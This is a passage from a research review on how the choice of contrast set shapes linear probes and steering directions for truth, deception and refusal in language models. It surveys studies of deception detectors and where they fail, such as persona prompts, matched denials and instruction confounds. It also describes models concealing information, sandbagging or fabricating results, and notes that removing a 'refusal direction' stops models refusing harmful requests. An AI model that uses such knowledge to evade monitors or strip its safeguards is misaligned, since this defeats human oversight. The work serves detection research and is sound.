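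In a further experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, without any reward training, 15 different system prompts telling it to deceive rivals. Jayabahu compared the prompts by training a new probe on the ally trials for each one, and also by training a single probe on a reference prompt and keeping it frozen for the other 14. The frozen probe never scored below 0.875 on rival trials. The retrained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and on their own these scores could suggest that some prompts reverse how the model represents truth.

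The gap was largest for a prompt on which the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified that prompt's held-out ally trials perfectly. Testing on held-out examples, the usual check for a bad fit, cannot help here because the held-out ally trials have the same aliased labels as the training trials.

However, freezing a probe is not always better. Jayabahu made a version of the game in which the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On this version, with the reward-trained Gemma model, frozen probes from the original game fell as low as 0.282, while retrained ones reached 1.000.

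### Limits of the game

The training sets behind the 0.006 and 1.000 results differed in size as well as in labels. Training on both roles used 700 trials, and training on allies used about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so we can't credit the whole improvement to separating the two labels. The improvement also required rival trials with known answers, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no labelled lies to train on.

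The most important limit, according to Jayabahu, is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it may be reading a copy of the input rather than something the model worked out. The version with two quantities tests this, because the model has to infer the bit. With a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying in that version, but none of the models Jayabahu tried deceived rivals reliably when they had to infer the bit.

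Reading the bit from the activations also does not show that the model believes or uses it. When Jayabahu added the better probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always misled rivals, at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful. The results from the game do not show that aliasing caused the below-chance scores in other studies, only that such a score is not enough to conclude that a model no longer represents the truth.

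### The same problem for differences of means

Jayabahu's probes are trained classifiers, but aliasing affects a difference of means in the same way. If two labels agree on every example, they split the examples into the same positive and negative sets, so both labels give the same difference-of-means vector. The argument about AUROC also applies, since it does not depend on where the scores come from.

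A simple model shows what the vector contains. Let τ be +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The prescribed answer is then τ × r. Suppose that the truth contributes a vector t to the activation and the prescribed answer a vector s:

activation = baseline + τt + τrs.

On ally trials, r is 1, so the mean for bit 1 is baseline + t + s, the mean for bit 0 is baseline − t − s, and the difference is 2(t + s). The direction therefore contains both aliased features. On rival trials, the corresponding difference is 2(t − s). Projecting it onto the ally direction gives the average gap between the scores of rival trials with bit 1 and those with bit 0:

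2(t + s) · 2(t − s) = 4(|t|² − |s|²).

The ally direction tends to rank rival trials correctly if t is longer than s, and backwards if s is longer. If the two are equally long, it doesn't separate rival trials on average. We can't determine which case holds from the ally trials, because they give only the sum t + s.

Using equal numbers of ally and rival trials in both the positive and the negative set solves the problem in this model, because the s terms cancel and the direction is 2t. Balancing the sets changes the foil as well as the fact, since the negative set now contains bit-0 trials with both kinds of user.

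A few rival trials may not be enough. Let t be (1, 0), s be (0, 2) and the baseline be zero. With ally trials alone, the direction is (2, 4), which gives a rival trial with bit 1 a score of −6 and one with bit 0 a score of 6. If 20% of the trials in each set involve rivals, the labels are no longer perfectly aliased, but the direction is (2, 2.4) and still ranks rival trials backwards. The ranking is correct only if the share of rivals exceeds 37.5%. A trained classifier can rank rival trials correctly with a smaller share, because training can adjust its weights to fit the few rival examples.

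### Truth directions and the word "not"

Researchers ran into this problem earlier with ordinary true and false statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and got high accuracy even on topics left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the sentences contained hardly any negations. They rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

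Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83%, depending on the layer, to 37–41% when the facts were negated. For statements about companies, it fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original, affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with 550 negated sentences on the other subject. Accuracy on the negated statements rose only to 53–63%.

They list properties that always or nearly always coincide with truth on the original data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". A probe for the first property would label every negated sentence false and be right about half the time. The scores on negated facts were lower, around 40%, which suggests that something else was also involved, perhaps whether the sentence would have been true without its "not". That label agrees with truth on every affirmative sentence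 and disagrees with it on every negated one, just as the prescribed answer agrees with truth for allies and disagrees with it for rivals.

Contrast-consistent search has the same problem, even though it uses no truth labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. A probe can do this by giving a high value to every sentence without "not" and a low value to every sentence with it. Levinstein and Herrmann found this in two of the three layers they tested. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, but its accuracy was only about 55%.

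Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a formula of the same form as above, with affirmative and negated statements in place of allies and rivals. In their analysis, a general truth direction points from false to true for both kinds of statement, while a polarity-sensitive direction does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones. Training on affirmative statements alone yields a mixture of the two directions. Jayabahu points out the parallel, in which the polarity-sensitive direction corresponds to the prescribed answer.

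Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in LLaMA3-8B from affirmative and negated statements. The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. Balancing the two sets worked in this model, not only in the algebra. A plain difference of means computed from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements classified statements on new topics with 92% accuracy, close to the 95% of logistic regression.

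The failure on negated statements does not occur in every model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe, including a difference of means, on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in eight Llama models. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in the two smallest models, succeeded on four in the middle-sized ones and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes. In terms of the formula, the general direction may be longer relative to the polarity-sensitive one in more capable models, although they did not measure this. A researcher with only affirmative statements still could not tell whether a probe would fail on negated ones in their model.

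### Aliases that remain after a repair

Adding negated statements removes one property that coincides with truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann remark that other such properties are harder to remove. Bürger and colleagues found one in their own data. After they removed both of their directions from the activations, another direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A truth direction computed from one topic can therefore include a feature specific to that topic.

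von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a more general alias in probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements. In one version, the user asks the model to state a fact, and the researchers supply a true or false statement as its reply. A true reply follows the instruction and a false one does not, so truth coincides with compliance. To separate them, the researchers asked questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer ignored the instruction, as in "(13)", and the wrong one followed it, as in "[11]".

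In Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.105, and a version trained on bare statements without any instruction had 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe with additional examples in which the system prompt required the wrong answer, so a true reply broke the instruction. Its AUROC was 1.000, though they expect that other confounding features remain. In Gemma 4, an existing probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied did almost perfectly on this test and two similar ones. But it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers both followed a prompt to play a character with false beliefs.

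Labels can also be aliased in part, as in experiments that contrast instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. Jayabahu calculates how often "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" when the two instructions are equally common:

agreement = ½[(1 − rate of lying when told to be honest) + rate of lying when told to deceive].

If the rates are 2% and 90%, the labels agree on 94% of trials, so a probe can score well on one label by tracking the other. Jayabahu found that probes could distinguish the two instructions even from inserted responses that stated no value for the bit and so could not be lies about it. A high score for distinguishing the instructions therefore does not show that a probe detects lying.

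### Several differences between fact and foil

Lipton left open what an explanation requires when fact and foil differ in more than one cause. Aliasing is an especially hard case because the differences never occur separately in the data. *Inference to the Best Explanation in the Catch-22* (Scholl, 2014) discusses a proposal from Lipton's 1991 book for deciding which differences matter. Under this proposal, investigators should prefer a difference that would provide a good explanation, meaning one that specifies a mechanism, is precise and fits with their other explanations.

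This helps somewhat with Jayabahu's game. The final layer feeds directly into the model's output, so the prescribed answer could dominate there, and the backward rankings did appear in later layers. But final-layer probes trained on aliased labels scored 0.006 for truth in Gemma and 0.969 in Mistral, so a general rule favoring either label would have been wrong for one of the two models.

Lipton's main example suggests a more reliable approach. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis worked at Vienna's maternity hospital, where childbed fever killed about 10% of patients in the division that trained medical students and 3% in the division that trained midwives. The students also performed autopsies, and Semmelweis suspected that they carried matter from the corpses to the patients. Patients treated by students were also the ones exposed to this matter, so more data on deaths in the two divisions could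 not have shown which factor caused the difference. Semmelweis made the doctors and students wash their hands, which removed the matter while the students continued to treat patients. Mortality in their division then fell below that in the midwives' division.

Adding rival trials or negated statements also creates cases in which the candidate explanations make different predictions. But this separates only the explanations the researcher has thought of. Scholl agrees with Lipton that even a careful experiment may leave unknown differences in place.

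Scholl argues against Steven Rappaport's proposal to shorten the list of candidates by dismissing any that has occurred before without the effect. Under this rule, if people have often sung on the street corner without the leaves moving, the singing does not explain why the leaves are moving now. Scholl objects that most causes work only in combination with others. Flipping the switch on a coffee machine produces no coffee if the water tank is empty, but it is still a cause when the tank is full. Similarly, the high score in Mistral would not have justified dismissing the prescribed answer as an explanation of what the same kind of probe measured in Gemma.

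## Deception directions computed against different foils

Experiments on deception most often contrast a model told to deceive with the same model told to be honest. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues used this contrast to build a well-known detector, a logistic regression probe, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, published in February 2025. As in the earlier design with prepared statements, the fact is the model's state while it processes a statement under a deceptive system prompt, and the foil is its state on the same statement under an honest one.

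The probe learned only from simple facts, but it transferred to much more elaborate deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that its AUROC exceeded 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The paper also reports that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and that later researchers found false alarms on fiction and role-play. The foil may be one reason. Deception and fiction both depart from plain statements of fact, and the negative set contained no fiction from which the probe could learn to tell them apart.

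### Fifty-seven pairs of instructions

Natarajan and colleagues studied how much such a detector depends on its instructions. They had a language model write 57 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts. Sixteen pairs each target one kind of deception, such as white lies, evasion or concealment. Seven control pairs concern behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, and the other 34 rephrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

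They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the spread in the probes' AUROCs among these factors, and did the same on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Factor | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
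| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The factual statements account for a small share, as expected, because every statement appears in both sets and its subject cannot help separate the sets. The shares also depend on how widely each factor varied. For example, the Gemma experiment covered only three layers, and a wider range might have made the layer look more important.

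Natarajan and colleagues then tested the Gemma probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses that the model had written itself. The default pair, from Goldowsky-Dill's study, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, which they chose using samples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 deception-specific pairs for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

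The gains were uneven. When the model had to convince a user of a falsehood, the default pair had an AUROC of 0.984, and the best specific pair scored 0.985. When the model was under pressure to lie about well-known facts, the default pair scored 0.374, below chance, while a pair about giving convenient answers instead of accurate ones scored 0.697. For deliberate underperformance, prompts about concealment worked best, but they raised the AUROC only from 0.518 to 0.657.

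The mean of 0.797 is a ceiling, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the pair for each dataset after seeing how all 16 pairs performed on it. Someone monitoring a deployed model would have to choose without those results. Picking the highest of 16 scores also favors pairs that scored well by chance, especially on small datasets. The smallest has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, and an AUROC near 0.7 on so few cases has a standard error of about 0.07.

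Luck does not explain the whole gain, however. The pair that Natarajan and colleagues found best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new test sets, each for a known type of deception. The probe meant for that type beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but was among the three best in only 8. Many of the probes did well on several of these test sets, which suggests that the probes partly detect something common to different kinds of deception.

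On individual responses, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another, so replacing one of these contrasts with another changed little. But the probe for counterfeit evidence formed a cluster of its own.

The study shows that the contrast matters, but not how much of the effect comes from the foil, because both prompts differ from pair to pair. In the pair for overt lies, the honest prompt is "State the ground truth exactly as given", and the dishonest one is an instruction to do the opposite. In the pair for evasion, the honest prompt is an instruction to answer directly and concisely, and the dishonest one is an instruction to deflect. A model can be direct and still lie, so the second foil represents directness as much as honesty.

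### The instruction to lie and the lie

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intent to deceive. But a probe could also succeed by detecting which instruction the model received, regardless of what the model then did. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides evidence on this possibility from four Gemma 3 models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

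In Kumar's main dataset, the model answers factual questions under an honest system prompt and under one asking for deliberately false answers. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998, but in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. For the 4B model, the AUROC was 0.998 with only the successful lies as positive cases and 0.999 with only these correct answers. For the 27B model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998.

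The probe therefore separates answers given under one instruction from answers given under another, whether or not they are lies. It may detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, but Kumar thinks the equal scores favour the simpler explanation that it detects the type of prompt.

These correct answers could also serve as a different foil. In the constructed example with four foils, foil D consisted of truthful answers given despite an instruction to deceive, so the instruction cancelled out. Kumar's data contain hundreds of such answers for each model, but they are in the positive set. Moving them to the negative set would contrast lying with telling the truth under the same instruction. The two sets might still differ in other ways, since a model may fail to lie mainly on certain kinds of question.

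Kumar also compared this contrast with two others. One uses role-play conversations in which a character behaves honestly or deceptively. The other comes from MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its statements when nothing encourages it to lie. In the 27B model, the probe trained on instruction data scored 0.460 on the role-play data and 0.147 on the MASK data, while the probe trained on role-play data scored 0.774 on the instruction data and 0.222 on the MASK data. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the target dataset did not improve transfer on average.

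The pattern varied greatly with model size. On the MASK data, the probe from instructions scored 0.753 in the 12B model, and the probe from role-play scored 0.854 in the 4B model. These datasets also differ in their topics, prompts and kinds of lie, so the different results show only that the contrasts are not interchangeable.

### Changes of writing style

A further experiment kept the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions but asked for both kinds of answer in an unusual style, such as a pirate's, a poet's or a robot's. Since fact and foil share the style, it cannot be used to predict the label. Nevertheless, a probe trained only on plain prose had a mean AUROC of 0.485 across eight styles in the 27B model.

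Kumar then added honest and deceptive answers in four of the styles to the training data. The new probe had a mean AUROC of 0.983 on the four held-out styles. Kumar attributes the earlier failure to narrow training data, but the new probe also used a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained only on plain prose scored 0.921 on the same held-out styles, compared with 0.485 at the old layer. The added styles account for the remaining rise to 0.983.

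In this experiment, changing the layer had a larger effect than broadening the positive and negative sets. The layer had only a small effect in Natarajan's study, which covered fewer layers and did not vary the style. These results also show why a difference between two probes can't safely be attributed to their foils if something else also changed.

### True and false answers under one persona

Another approach is to keep the detector fixed and change the foil in the test. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with 15 personas who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a member of the ruling party in Orwell's *1984*. For each persona, they asked Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models roughly 100 questions that the persona would get wrong. They collected one false answer to each question in character and one true answer under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

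In the first test, the false answer follows a persona prompt, such as a flat-earther's, and the true answer follows a neutral one, so a probe can succeed by telling the prompts apart. In the second test, the same true answer follows the persona prompt, as if the flat-earther had said that the Earth is round. The false answers and their prompts are the same in both tests, so only the foil changes.

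The table gives results for Llama, with the contrast that the original researchers used to train each probe.

| Training contrast | AUROC, true answer under neutral prompt | AUROC, true answer under persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same statement after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with an incentive for honesty or for deception | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Reply to "Did you lie?" after an honest or deceptive answer | 0.901 | 0.328 |
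| True or dishonest reply in the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True or false statement, affirmative or negated | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The same, plus true and false replies to orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two probes are Goldowsky-Dill's, and von Klinski and colleagues designed the last. In the first three training contrasts, the prompt or scenario differs between the honest and deceptive sets. In the other three, the label can't be inferred from the instructions before the reply, and the probes trained on them lost at most 0.014 when the test foil changed. This fits the idea that a probe may learn any difference between its two sets, including a difference in the prompt.

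One earlier probe does not fit this pattern as well. It used nearly the same statements and instructions as the probe in the first row, with "untruthful" where Goldowsky-Dill's team wrote "dishonest", but its score fell only from 0.921 to 0.824. Its designers found the direction through a principal component analysis of paired differences instead of logistic regression, and the two probes read different layers, so the foil alone cannot explain why the earlier probe's score fell less.

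Under the persona prompt, the true answer also departs from the role and is one the model was unlikely to give. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the effect of likelihood separately, using worked examples that rewarded wrong answers and so made the false answer more likely than the true one. On this test, Goldowsky-Dill's instruction probe had an AUROC of 0.399, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000. Likelihood may therefore help explain why the instruction probe fails under a persona, but not why the "Did you lie?" probe does.

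Natarajan and colleagues noticed a similar problem with a prompt that cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson and asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. They suggest that the default probe may flag truthful answers when the role calls for a lie.

Whether a low score is a failure depends on what the detector is meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say, because a user can be misled either way. Someone looking for an intention to deceive might not want a detector to flag a model for playing a flat-earther when asked. The same persona answers could reasonably be positive examples for one detector and negative examples for the other.

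### Contrasts between groups of roles

Role-play can also supply the training contrast. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) proposed a method in which a model plays several deceptive characters and several honest ones. The difference of means between the two groups gives a direction without any labelled lies. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues rebuilt this direction in Llama-3.3-70B. Their fact was eight roles, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and their foil was seven, such as a fact checker and an ombudsman.

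The direction was tested on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by several models. In one of its datasets, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. The direction had an AUROC of 0.148 on these lies at layer 20, so it usually ranked honest answers above them. At layer 40, the AUROC was 0.593.

All eight deceptive roles mislead people by controlling what they disclose, but 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues therefore added four deceptive roles that know the answer but claim not to. They also added six honest roles, three that don't know the answer and three that know it and say so. Adding these roles raised the AUROC to 0.882 at layer 20 and 0.912 at layer 40.

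The sizes of the groups show what the change did to the direction. Four of the 12 deceptive roles and six of the 13 honest ones are new, so

widened direction = 0.54 × (original contrast) + 0.46 × (contrast between the new roles) + 0.13 × (original deceptive mean − new deceptive mean).

The widened direction is thus a nearly even mixture of two contrasts, with a small correction because the new roles make up different shares of the two groups. Its result on denials depends heavily on what the second contrast measures.

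That contrast largely measured the wording of a denial. With a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. Most honest answers in the dataset claim knowledge, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge would give an AUROC of 0.916.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

Al Zami and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing lies with honest denials. One comparison keeps only the replies that deny knowledge: 125 of the 139 lies but just 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so it mainly changes the foil. The AUROC of the widened direction fell from 0.912 to 0.670.

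A stricter comparison keeps only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This leaves 78 lies and 112 honest denials, on which the widened direction had an AUROC of 0.721. Al Zami and colleagues also tested 1,000 random directions, and the middle 95% of their AUROCs reached up to 0.733, so the persona direction did no better than some random ones. On the full dataset, where differences in wording also help separate lies from honest denials, the top of the random range was 0.926.

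A direction can evidently rank many lies correctly even when its two sets of roles were not meant to contrast lying with honesty. One direction used no deceptive roles and contrasted flatterers, yes-men and other agreeable characters with critics, skeptics and other blunt ones. With the denial dataset left out, its average AUROC was 0.936, slightly above the 0.917 of the widened deception direction.

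It is also unclear whether the new roles helped because of their subject. Widening the direction raised the average AUROC across five datasets by 0.101. But when Al Zami and colleagues built groups from unrelated roles and widened them by the same numbers of roles, about one in six of these random widenings gained at least as much. The widened direction still outperformed directions from two entirely random groups, so its roles had some relevance.

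In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, this direction transferred across datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset. In Qwen it transferred worse, with an average AUROC of 0.453 compared with 0.559 for the probes. Qwen had often failed to play the roles convincingly, but a second attempt that improved its role-playing raised the direction's average AUROC only to 0.469.

The change of roles made no visible difference to steering. Al Zami and colleagues tested Llama on 27 scenarios in which it had an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Adding either the widened or the original direction reduced the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random directions did not have this effect. The steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, which may be how the steering worked. An AI assistant scored all the answers without knowing which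 direction had produced each one.

### A contrast between knowing and not knowing

When a lie and an honest denial use the same words, they differ in whether the model can answer the question. Al Zami and colleagues tried to isolate this difference with what they call a knowledge direction. They used 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about private and unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they inserted the same denial as the model's reply, once in each of two wordings, and recorded the activations on the reply.

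The fact in this contrast is the model's state during a false denial, after a question it can answer. The foil is its state during an identical denial after an unanswerable question. Because the reply is the same in both sets, it cancels in the subtraction. Neither set contains a lie that the model chose to tell.

The table compares this direction with the best persona direction on identically worded lies and honest denials. A useful result should exceed the top of the random range.

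| Model | Knowledge direction | Best persona direction | Top of random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly exceeded the random range in Llama and Mistral, narrowly exceeded it in Qwen, and did not exceed it in Gemma. Al Zami and colleagues had to reconstruct the comparisons for Qwen and Gemma. The Gemma comparison contains only 34 lies and matches only the opening sentence of each reply. In Mistral, one persona direction also exceeded the random range, so the claim that persona directions follow only the wording does not hold for every model.

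The questions can still differ when the reply is held fixed. A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time without access to the model. Al Zami and colleagues had the AI assistant Claude write a second set with more closely matched questions, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 86%. The direction computed from the second set had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first direction, so the closer matching hardly changed it.

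The foil also differs from the honest denials in the test, because it uses questions nobody can answer, while the denials concern questions that have answers the model does not know. The direction may therefore reflect what the model knows, or something about the kind of question it has read. Al Zami and colleagues say their results are consistent with the first explanation but do not establish it. An ordinary probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions at the same layer scored 0.779 on the Llama comparison, which is not statistically different from 0.793.

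Other tests gave mixed results. Another test of denied knowledge used versions of Llama and Mistral that researchers had trained to conceal a user's gender. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 in Llama, above a random range that reached 0.824, but only 0.440 in Mistral. On all the harmful-question answers in Llama, it scored 0.865, but only 0.349 after Al Zami and colleagues removed the component associated with the wording of denials. In Gemma, it ranked instructed lies mostly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.277.

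### Deception with and without an instruction

Luikham compared two contrasts in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For example, in the instructed setting, the model plays a fleet operator whose delivery vehicle needed human help, and a user asks whether the vehicle completed the trip by itself. The model's response when told to deceive is the fact, and its response to the same scenario when told to be honest is the foil.

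In the spontaneous setting, the prompt gives the model a reason to deceive but no instruction about honesty. In one case, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would bring heavy fines. The fact is a set of responses that another language model judged deceptive, and the foil is a set of honest responses to similar temptations. Luikham computed separate directions for fabrication (inventing false information) and omission (withholding relevant information).

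How closely the instructed and spontaneous directions agree depends on which tokens the activations come from. On the response tokens at layer 35, their cosine similarity was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. At the last token of the prompt, the similarities were only 0.052 and 0.008. At that point, the instructed prompts already give the model different instructions, whereas the spontaneous prompts offer similar temptations and the model has not yet written anything.

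Detection transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous responses had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous responses, and Luikham had to train it at the last prompt token to get this result. When classifying the type of deception, probes trained on instructed responses correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

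The difference between the foils may explain this. A probe trained in the instructed setting can learn to detect the instruction, which does not help on spontaneous cases. Without an instruction to detect, a probe trained in the spontaneous setting has to use some other feature, which may also be present when the model deceives on request. Luikham makes the related suggestion that noisier labels in the spontaneous data discouraged the probes from relying on features specific to that setting.

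For steering, the advantage was mostly reversed. The table gives average deception scores, from 0 to 100, for steering with directions computed at the last prompt token and scaled to the same length.

| Prompts and aim | Unsteered | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous: reduce fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous: increase fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
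| Spontaneous: reduce omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Spontaneous: increase omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to deceive: reduce fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Told to be honest: increase fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Told to deceive: reduce omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Told to be honest: increase omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The instructed direction was stronger in six of the eight comparisons, but the spontaneous one was better at both reducing and increasing omission on spontaneous prompts. Because the model rarely fabricated without an instruction, Luikham also looked at the few scenarios in which it had. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these responses honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random directions.

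The last prompt token gave the best steering directions, even though probes trained there on spontaneous prompts could barely predict whether the model would deceive (AUROC 0.604). A contrast can therefore work well for steering but poorly for detection at the same token position. A separate question is how far such effects, or a cosine similarity of 0.5, show that a direction is independent of its foil.

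In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) also contrasted deceptive and honest runs without instructing the model to deceive. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. In deceptive runs it invented a result or concealed the problem, and in honest runs it reported what had gone wrong. Both sets of runs therefore include an obstacle.

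For steering, Li and colleagues subtracted the deceptive mean from the honest one within each of five types of task, then averaged the five differences. This keeps differences in how often each type appears from affecting the direction. A separate detector flagged runs before any deception appeared, and adding the direction in those runs turned 56% of the selected deceptive runs into honest ones. The contrast works across these five types of obstacle, but it does not involve temptations such as fines.

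### How much the change of foil explains

The clearest effects came from changing the foil in a test while keeping the lies the same or nearly the same. Moving true answers under a persona prompt lowered one AUROC from 0.862 to 0.438, and removing honest answers that claim knowledge lowered another from 0.912 to 0.670. In both cases, something other than deception had raised the original score. A claim that a detector "detects deception" is therefore incomplete unless it describes the honest cases used for comparison.

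The evidence about training foils is weaker. Changing the instructions, roles or setting often had large effects, but it always changed the deceptive examples as well as the honest ones. Some changes to the contrast mattered little, including new factual statements used in both the honest and deceptive examples, several rewordings of the type of deception, and the extra roles when Al Zami and colleagues used them for steering. These results don't support a general rule that every new foil gives a substantially different direction.

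Some of these results are also better supported than others. The instruction pair accounted for a large share of the variance in two models, but Natarajan and colleagues tested the benefit of matching pairs to datasets only in Gemma 2 9B. The failures under a persona prompt appeared in all three models that von Klinski and colleagues tried. Kumar studied one family of models, while Luikham studied a single model, as did Li and colleagues. Natarajan's paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference and Kumar's at a workshop. The other four papers are preprints that have not been peer reviewed.

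A direct test of the training foil would keep the deceptive examples fixed and replace only the honest ones. Natarajan's 16 specific pairs contain the prompts for this. Pairing each of the 16 dishonest prompts with each of the 16 honest ones would give 256 contrasts, and a difference-of-means version would need only 32 average activations. Comparing the directions that share a dishonest prompt would show how much the foil changes them, and testing those directions on the same lies would measure the effect on detection.

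## Refusal directions: harmful against harmless, refused against answered

Refusal is a good case for testing the effect of a foil because researchers can separately classify the request as harmful or harmless and the reply as a refusal or an answer. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but the models sometimes do the opposite, so all four combinations occur.

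| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | It declines to write a defamatory article | It writes a fake news story |
| Harmless request | It declines to say how to "sever my employment with a company" | It lists the benefits of yoga |

Researchers usually record the activations before the model replies, so "refused" describes what the model goes on to do. A model that never made mistakes would refuse every harmful request and no others, so harmfulness and refusal would be perfectly aliased, as truth and the prescribed answer are on Jayabahu's ally trials.

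Suppose that a harmful request adds a vector h to the activation and a coming refusal adds a vector r. The five most useful contrasts then give these directions:

| Positive set | Negative set | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered | h + r |
| Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | r |
| Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | r |
| Harmful, refused | Harmless, refused | h |
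| Harmful, answered | Harmless, answered | h |

The contrast in the first row needs only the model's correct responses, but it mixes harmfulness with refusal. The cleaner contrasts each need examples of the model's mistakes, which are scarcer and may be unusual in other ways. Harmful requests that the model answers may be milder than most, and harmless requests that it refuses often contain an alarming word such as "kill".

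### The original refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their positive set contained 128 harmful instructions and their negative set 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They sorted the instructions by content rather than by the model's reply, but the models refused nearly all harmful requests and typically answered harmless ones, so the contrast was in effect the one in the first row.

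Arditi and colleagues computed a direction at each layer and at several token positions, then selected the one that best controlled refusal with little effect on other behaviour. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal in each model. The name "refusal direction" refers to its effect on the output, while the foil used to compute it was a set of harmless requests.

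In one example, Gemma 7B with the refusal direction added refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The harmfulness part of the direction may have led the model to process the request as harmful, or the refusal part may have led it to begin refusing and then supply a typical reason.

Later researchers have used the same name for a different contrast. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes its method as following the original work, but it subtracts the mean for prompts the model did not refuse from the mean for prompts it refused. In the simple model above, the two ways of sorting give

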